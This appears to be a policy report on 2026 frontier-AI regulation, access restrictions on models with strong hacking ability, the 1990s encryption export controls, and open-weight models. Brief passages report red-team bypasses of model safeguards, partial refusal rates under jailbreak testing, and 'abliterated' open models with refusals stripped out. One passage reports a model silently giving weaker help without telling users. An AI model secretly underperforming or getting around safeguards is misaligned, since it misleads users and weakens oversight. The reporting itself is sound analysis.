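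### What supporters reply

Supporters address the worry about newcomers mainly by proposing thresholds below which the rules would not apply. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it targets only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Anthropic would exempt any company below its proposed revenue and spending limits, and Hassabis would exempt any model below his proposed benchmarks.

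These two exemptions treat a successful small laboratory differently. Suppose a laboratory with $80 million in revenue spends $300 million a year on research and builds a model as capable as the best. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt it, but Hassabis's proposal would not. His version is better for safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. The cost to the laboratory would depend on how the body raised its money. If it charged each developer 0.1% of revenue, the laboratory would pay $80,000 and a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million. A flat fee of $2 million would take 2.5% of the laboratory's revenue and 0.02% of the larger company's.

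To make the board independent, Hassabis proposes including outside technical experts and people from the open-source community. This is weaker than FINRA's rule because he does not say these members would be a majority, and he reserves no seats for smaller developers. Even a well-chosen board can only use the evidence its staff can get, so guaranteed access to evidence may matter more than who is on the board.

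Supporters of testing disagree about whether voluntary tests can lead to something stricter. Hassabis argues for starting with voluntary tests because the tests are immature, and a compulsory test that measures the wrong thing could block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit AI safety laboratory, accepts the practical case for this but wants a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory. Without one, a company could take part until a test threatened its launch and then leave. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei would skip the voluntary stage and give a federal agency the power to block a release from the first day.

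Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major developers already test their models before release and also use outside testers. He thinks a law would have to attach consequences to the results, and that Amodei has not explained how. The criticism is fair, because the November essay proposes a power to block models without specifying what test result would trigger it. That omission would also give an agency the discretion that Sacks fears.

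### What a 30-day wait costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found that the leading model on its capability index stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day wait is about 60% of that time, but how much a developer loses by waiting depends on whether its rivals wait too.

Suppose developer A finishes a record-breaking model on day 0, 49 days after the previous leader released its model, and developer B finishes one better than A's on day 49.

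| Who waits 30 days | A releases | B releases | Days A's model leads | Days the previous leader's model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Only A | Day 30 | Day 49 | 19 | 79 |
| A and B | Day 30 | Day 79 | 49 | 79 |

If only A waits, it loses 30 of its 49 days in the lead. If both developers wait, A loses none of them, but customers get each new model a month later. Developers who want to be careful therefore have a good reason to prefer a compulsory rule, since under a voluntary one they would lose time in the lead to rivals that don't wait. This also explains why a company might sincerely ask for a law requiring a wait that it would not adopt alone.

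A delay that applies to all firms still favours some of them. The company leading when the rule begins keeps its lead for an extra 30 days, though only once. Developers below the threshold also gain, because they can release immediately while frontier releases are delayed. If the best open models are about four months behind, as the Townhall piece estimates, a month's delay at the frontier temporarily cuts the gap that customers see by a quarter. Such a rule could therefore help small developers who are catching up, until they reach the frontier.

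Unlike a fixed compliance cost, the loss from a delayed release grows with the sales the model would have made. A month's delay costs $100 million if the model would bring in $100 million a month, and $5 million if it would bring in $5 million. Both developers lose the same share of a year's sales, though a start-up with no other product is less able to bear the loss.

All of this assumes every review takes 30 days. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If the body could test only one model at a time, those four would take 120 days, and other developers would wait behind Google. A large company could use up much of the body's capacity without meaning to. The body could prevent this by testing closely related models together and publishing how long each developer waited. It could also cut the added delay to less than 30 days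 by running its review while developers finish their own tests.

Hassabis proposes *up to* 30 days, although Kahn's account gives "at least" 30. A developer can plan its launch around a maximum, but if 30 days were only the minimum, the body could keep asking for more time, much as the FDA could after Congress removed its deadline for reviewing drugs in 1962.

Amodei's proposed wait before a model helps build its successor would work differently, because it would recur with every generation. If the next model needs 180 days of research at the present speed, and the newest model makes research 25% faster, the work takes 144 days without a wait. With a 60-day wait, researchers do 60 days' work at the old speed and the remaining 120 days' work in 96 days, for a total of 156 days, only 12 more than without the wait.

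If the newest model makes research four times faster, the 60-day wait doubles the time the work takes, from 45 days to 90. The rule therefore slows research only a little while AI assists researchers, and much more once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time to study a new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. With the same fourfold speedup, that would add about ten days, so the trial will show more about whether the rule is workable than about how much a 60-day wait would slow research.

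Foreign competition is the most serious remaining objection. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 30-day delay in release would use up a small part of that lead, and developers could continue training in the meantime. A long delay for every generation of models could use up far more. Hassabis's proposed body could keep foreign models out of the American market, but it could not stop another government from building one for its own military.

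### Bills in Congress

None of these proposals has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June, then split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety provisions became the separate FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July and which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bills for a vote in December. For three years, the draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models, but not those on how people use them.

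House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass their AI legislation before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The legislation would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is about what INPO spent overseeing the nuclear industry in 2010, but CAISI would also have to pay for the computing power to test frontier models.

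Trahan has less reason to hurry, since her party is about to take control. Lau and colleagues report that she has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. It would also require disclosure and audits for AI that helps build better AI.

Two attempts at a quick Senate vote failed in September. On the 16th, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to a bill that would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it might cover software doctors use to check prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a committee to study the risks.

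On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator can block such a request, so neither failure shows what a majority wanted. But talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled by that day (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

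From January, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a Trump veto if everyone votes, they will need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump has opposed binding rules, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

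Democrats disagree with one another. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other proposals would require AI companies to hold a federal charter similar to a bank's. Cantwell's audits would burden a small frontier developer much less than a charter would, because the developer could operate while preparing for an audit.

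National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and document demands will come before any major law. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The article suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defence authorisation, as one way around a veto. It rates chip export controls and children's online safety as the most likely areas for legislation, but neither would require testing frontier models before release.

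## Restricted access to the strongest models in 2026

No American law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, but in 2026 many customers could not use the strongest models until a company or an official had cleared them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict access to models with advanced hacking abilities. In June the federal government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

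### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used the model in the same way, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough to prevent that.

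Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to repair important software. Ten of the 11 launch partners were large companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. The other was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The announcement did not include detailed admission criteria.

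Participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security bodies and let people who maintain open-source code apply for access through a separate programme. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. A scan with 100 million tokens of input and 10 million of output would cost $3,750, which is a much greater burden for an unpaid maintainer than for a large company.

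On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. The organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

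That criterion directs scarce places to the software that most people depend on, but it works against small firms. A five-person company that tests hospitals' defences may do valuable work even though few people use its code. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had also spent two months lobbying Anthropic for places, and large organisations can usually lobby better.

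The public got access to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but its filters passed many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. From then on, the company's restrictions mainly affected people working in those two fields.

From 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its verification programme, security teams outside Glasswing could apply for access to Mythos models. The rules in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

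| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
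| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government helps review applications |

A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates, publishes information about its services and documents a recent job. These requirements are reasonable for an established firm, but a new one would have to wait. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can enter only the lowest tier, and they need a paid account and a government identity document. Anthropic said it would move existing Glasswing members to the highest tier, so organisations it had chosen privately in the spring kept an advantage under the public rules.

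Prices also fell. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, which would cut the cost of the same scan to $1,200.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI opened its own scheme for security workers two months before Glasswing (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). According to TestingCatalog, the company later expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the principle as giving defenders broad access that increases with trust and safeguards.

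OpenAI planned stricter limits for GPT-6 Astra, which it announced on 1 September was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, without a person directing every stage. OpenAI planned to release the model soon but limit its most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

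OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra's restricted functions later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards. The 8.5% it did not refuse are a good reason to keep its most dangerous functions away from anonymous users.

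OpenAI also regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). This gives the company a reason to admit more customers when it safely can, but it may also tempt the company to admit the highest-spending customers before those who would do the most for public safety.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. Its letter, dated 12 June, required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

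The department used an "is informed" letter, an unpublished notice to a particular exporter that it needs a licence. Officials normally use such letters to stop sales to specific foreign parties that may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter also raised a legal question, because export law governs transfers of sensitive technology and the department was applying it to the mere use of a model.

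In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which relies on Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

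Anthropic reviewed the report and said that weaker models already on the market could do the same things. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker. The claim rests on the company's test of its own product, although Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed offline (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 companies and federal agencies were on the approved list, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Glasswing had around 200 members at the time. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials could vet the 100 organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had made Fable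 5 available.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to some American organisations, because Anthropic was negotiating with the government over access for its other partners at home and abroad. A foreign electricity company or agency in Glasswing could have gone without its best defensive tool for longer than an American one.

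According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile built a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Early access could do more for safety than the new filter, because it lets officials raise concerns before customers depend on a model.

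The order may also create lasting costs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers may now need ways to check users' nationality. The cost of these checks is largely fixed, so they would burden a small software company more than a bank that already verifies its customers.

### GPT-5.6 and "the government picking the customers"

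While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Trump's June order had called for a voluntary testing system, but agencies had not yet built it.

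OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies on 26 June. It called the arrangement voluntary, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the participants' names with the government. But Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials responded.

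Most customers could not request access to the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* states that there was no application or waiting list and that participants needed an OpenAI account representative, whom a small firm may not have. Individuals were ineligible. Membership of Trusted Access for Cyber did not help, so a security worker whose identity OpenAI had already verified could be excluded. The limits also covered the two cheaper models and every use, including ordinary office work. They were much less targeted than the restriction OpenAI later placed on Astra's security functions.

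Altman accepted part of the government's case. In a post that SmarterX quotes, he wrote that a required preview period for testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Officials may know which companies foreign spies have penetrated, so they could help with vetting. But a fixed testing period would not require them to choose which 20 companies get a better product than their competitors.

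OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026). The restriction had lasted 13 days. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, refused only 59% of prohibited requests in later tests described by the National CIO Review. Testers may have found new techniques by then, but official clearance still did not mean that the safeguards were hard to defeat.

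### Why defenders might go first

A software flaw is dangerous from the moment an attacker can find it until users install a patch. Suppose a company needs 30 days to write and test a patch, and its customers take another 60 days to install it. Attackers may have 90 days to exploit the flaw if they get a new model on the same day as defenders, but only 30 if defenders get it 60 days earlier. People who never had access to the model also benefit, because they use the patched software.

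This argument depends on how long defenders' head start lasts. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. A temporary restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if everyone eventually gets similar abilities.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This is good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic says the difficulty now lies in confirming, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said they expected attackers using AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term. It is harder to establish whether Glasswing prevented attacks, because an attack that never happened leaves no record.

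CyberScoop also reports that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Small firms without Mythos could therefore still improve their defences. For an open-source project with one maintainer, help fixing flaws may be more useful than a stronger model that finds more of them. Open-source projects can apply to a fund for such repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*.

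Keeping the group small also reduces the risk of misuse. If each member has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker misuse its access, the chance of at least one failure is about 2% with 20 members and 18% with 200. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the best security tools. At the same failure rate, some misuse would be almost certain with that many users, so wide access requires safeguards that still work after an attacker gains access.

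### Whether admitted firms gain a lead

An admitted security company could sell a better service, any admitted software maker could repair its products before its competitors do, and both could learn to work with a kind of model that others have never used. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners in April. A competitor outside Glasswing could not apply for a Mythos model through the public verification programme until October.

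Some of the advantage may outlast a particular model. Glasswing members share what they learn with one another. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members on a common scale for rating how serious failures of an AI model's safeguards are. Governments may one day use that scale to decide when to intervene, and the firms that helped write it will understand it best. Critics raised the same objection to letting frontier developers design Hassabis's tests.

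So far, the case for such a lead in the market rests on argument rather than measurement. Axios named it in June as something to watch for. In August the security company ArmorCode announced that Anthropic had accepted it into the verification programme (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). The announcement suggests that firms think admission impresses customers, but it does not show that ArmorCode's products improved or that it won business from anyone.

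A study of how restricted access affects firms could compare applicants that narrowly qualified for access with those that narrowly failed, tracking their sales and the number of flaws in their products. This would be better than comparing CrowdStrike with a small firm outside Glasswing, because CrowdStrike was already much larger. Outside researchers would need the application records, which Anthropic has.

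The lead from access to the strongest models is probably small for firms outside cybersecurity and biology, at least since June. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The gap was wider before Fable 5 appeared. For nine weeks, Glasswing members had the best coding model Anthropic knew of, though they were supposed to use it for defence.

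The advantage a firm gains from early access to any one model may also be brief. On Anthropic's main cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%. A firm that got only the earlier model first would soon lose its advantage, but the advantage could last if the same firms always get new models first.

Anthropic may gain more from restricted access than its partners do. Its own security product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security firms need separate approval for each service or product they build with the programme's special access, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason, since it cannot see who a vendor's customers are, but the rule also limits companies that compete with Claude Security.

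### Refusing a customer for commercial reasons

A company can refuse to supply a model for reasons that have little to do with dangerous abilities. On 28 August OpenAI told Elon Musk's SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX had just bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before.

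OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure safety. But according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could still use its models inside Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI. The decision therefore did little to keep dangerous abilities from anyone. IDC thinks it strengthened Codex, OpenAI's competing product.

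OpenAI's refusal to supply Cursor was therefore mainly commercial, even if its distrust of SpaceX is sincere, so the case is weak evidence about how safety rules affect competition. It does show that a start-up can lose a supplier without posing any danger, and that the supplier may also be a competitor. Cursor had 76 days' notice, whereas Anthropic's customers had none in June.

Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to build other frontier models are harder to classify. At first, Anthropic had the model give weaker help with such work without telling the user. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible.

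Anthropic cited both national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that critics suspected the company of wanting to hold back competitors. Anthropic could have been motivated by both safety and competition. If it refused to grant an exception to a well-secured laboratory that posed little danger but competed with it, the safety reason would look much weaker.

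### What would make access fair

The arrangements differed greatly in how much a rejected customer could learn or do.

| | Glasswing in April | Anthropic's programme since October | June export order | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | General description only | Detailed, for each tier | None | None |
| Appeal | None announced | Can reapply to Anthropic after seven days | None published; Anthropic negotiated | No public application |
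| Duration | Six months before the new tiers | No end date | 18 days | 13 days |
| Who was at a disadvantage | Firms whose software had few users | Individuals, who can enter only the lowest tier | Foreign nationals, and in practice every user | Individuals, and firms without an account representative |

The strongest feature of Anthropic's present programme is its published criteria, but its appeal process is weak because a refused applicant has to reapply to the same company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A customer that loses access can try OpenAI or, for some work, an open-weight model. This competition makes a company's decision easier to accept than a government's, which can affect every American developer at once.

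The government's restrictions were shorter but unpredictable in length. A business could not have known on 12 June that Fable 5 would return within three weeks. The government also treated the two developers differently, giving Anthropic a legal order after it had launched its models but sending OpenAI a request before launch. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months, so some people will suspect a grudge. The later request to OpenAI is evidence against that, but without published criteria, no outsider can be sure.

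Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, whose proposal for light federal rules was discussed earlier, similarly describes informal licensing without consistent rules. Both criticize the process, and a person can agree with them and still believe that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic takes that position and wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

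A fairer system would tell applicants what they must prove and base those requirements on the danger. Applicants' identity, good security and permission to test the systems they want to test are relevant, but whether they have an account representative is not. Rejected applicants would get reasons and a prompt review by someone who did not make the first decision. The developer's competitors would face the same criteria as everyone else. Publishing the criteria would help some impostors prepare, but reviewers could still keep their methods of detecting fraud secret.

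Each restriction also needs a condition for ending it, such as better safeguards or other developers publicly releasing equally capable models. Otherwise a head start for defenders could become a permanent privilege. Small applicants would also need help with costs, since an open-source maintainer cannot easily meet a bank's security standards. From 15 December, even Anthropic's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will stop accepting long-lived access keys.

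Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could decide who gets access without selling a competing product itself. But if it relied on the leading developers for money and expertise, it would raise the same doubts as Hassabis's standards body.

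## Export licences for encryption, and rules for open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict access to their strongest models in 2026 because those models run on servers the companies control. Nobody can restrict an open-weight model that way once people have copied it. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it required licences to export encryption software that fitted on a floppy disk.

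### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits (bits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until the end of 1996, American law classified strong encryption as a munition. Anyone could use it within the United States, but exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications.

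From 1992 officials quickly approved mass-market programs for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most other people. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find the right one in three and a half hours. Those machines would have needed about 26 years to find a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values, and far longer than the age of the universe to find a 128-bit key.

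As a compromise, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international edition of its office software, Notes, but gave the NSA 24 of the bits. The agency then had to guess only 40 bits to break a key, while everyone else had to guess all 64.

Individuals had a harder time with the rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence. He relied on donations and volunteer lawyers for three years, until prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

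The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but that a disk containing the source code printed in it needed a licence. PGP's supporters therefore exported a later version of the program as printed books, and volunteers in Norway scanned the pages and put the program online.

### The Bernstein case and the rules of 2000

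Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of a short encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The following year, a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech.

In May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and left rejected applicants no effective way to challenge them in court. The ruling never became binding because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing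 took place.

The government had been loosening its export controls for several years. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover users' keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. Publishers of freely available encryption source code only had to email officials a copy of the code or its web address, and they did not have to wait for a reply. In 2021 the department dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard methods.

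### What the encryption controls cost and achieved

The controls were meant to preserve the NSA's ability to read foreign communications. They could do this even if some foreigners got strong encryption, as long as most people kept using the weak encryption that came with their software. The National Research Council concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It estimated that American companies lost at least a few hundred million dollars in sales a year. The intelligence gained is secret, so outsiders cannot compare it with those losses.

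A large company could pay export lawyers and maintain two versions of a product. Zimmermann gave his program away, so he had no sales revenue to pay a lawyer. Some open-source work took place outside the United States. Eric Young, for example, wrote a free encryption library in Australia, and other programmers later turned it into OpenSSL, which much of the web came to rely on.

The controls also harmed users, including Americans. The council noted that companies often sold one weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. In 2015, long after the controls had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, which their software still supported.

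These problems are a reason to be cautious about licensing anything that people can copy, but AI models differ from encryption in important ways. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that finds software flaws can also help an attacker. One programmer could write PGP, but training a model near the frontier costs many millions of dollars, so governments have far fewer sources to watch. Bernstein's legal argument is also weaker for AI, because programmers read source code to learn from it, and nobody can read billions of model weights in the same way.

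In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring export licences for model weights, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

### Why a duty to safeguard can work as a ban

The company behind a closed model can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious customers, ban them, fix weaknesses, or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Refusal training remains in the published file, but users can undo it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which are copies with the tendency to refuse removed. Many are available on Hugging Face.

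| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Possible | Too late, but possible beforehand |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Stays in place | Stays in place unless someone trains the model on that material |
| Refusal training | Works unless users find a way around it | Users can remove it |
| Filters and monitoring | Developer can apply them to every user | Only if whoever runs the copy chooses to |
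| Banning users | Possible | Impossible |
| Fixing or withdrawing the model | Possible | Old copies remain in use |

A duty to cut off dangerous users would therefore require developers of open-weight models to keep their weights private. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) extends the argument to licences, export controls and uncertain liability, which are all easier to handle for a company that keeps control of its model. Small-developer exemptions help only until an open model crosses the threshold. The article would still accept a rule requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with the government and write down why they decided to publish.

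Such a rule sets the same requirement for open and closed developers, but open developers have fewer ways to respond to a bad test result. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, a closed developer can add a filter and test again, while an open developer has to make the model itself safer or not publish it. This difference comes from the technology, and a legislature could remove it only by accepting more risk from open models.

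In October 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. Its July 2024 report compared three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) recommended the second, with no restrictions on the models then available, partly because open weights let small companies, researchers and non-profits build on earlier work.

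NTIA's recommendation applied only "at this time". The government was to collect and evaluate evidence, then act on it, possibly by restricting access. NTIA also admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. People who cite the report today as an official finding that open weights are safe are misreading it. Whether the recommendation still holds depends on how capable open models have become since.

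### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open model, finding the first closed model that performed about as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
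| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

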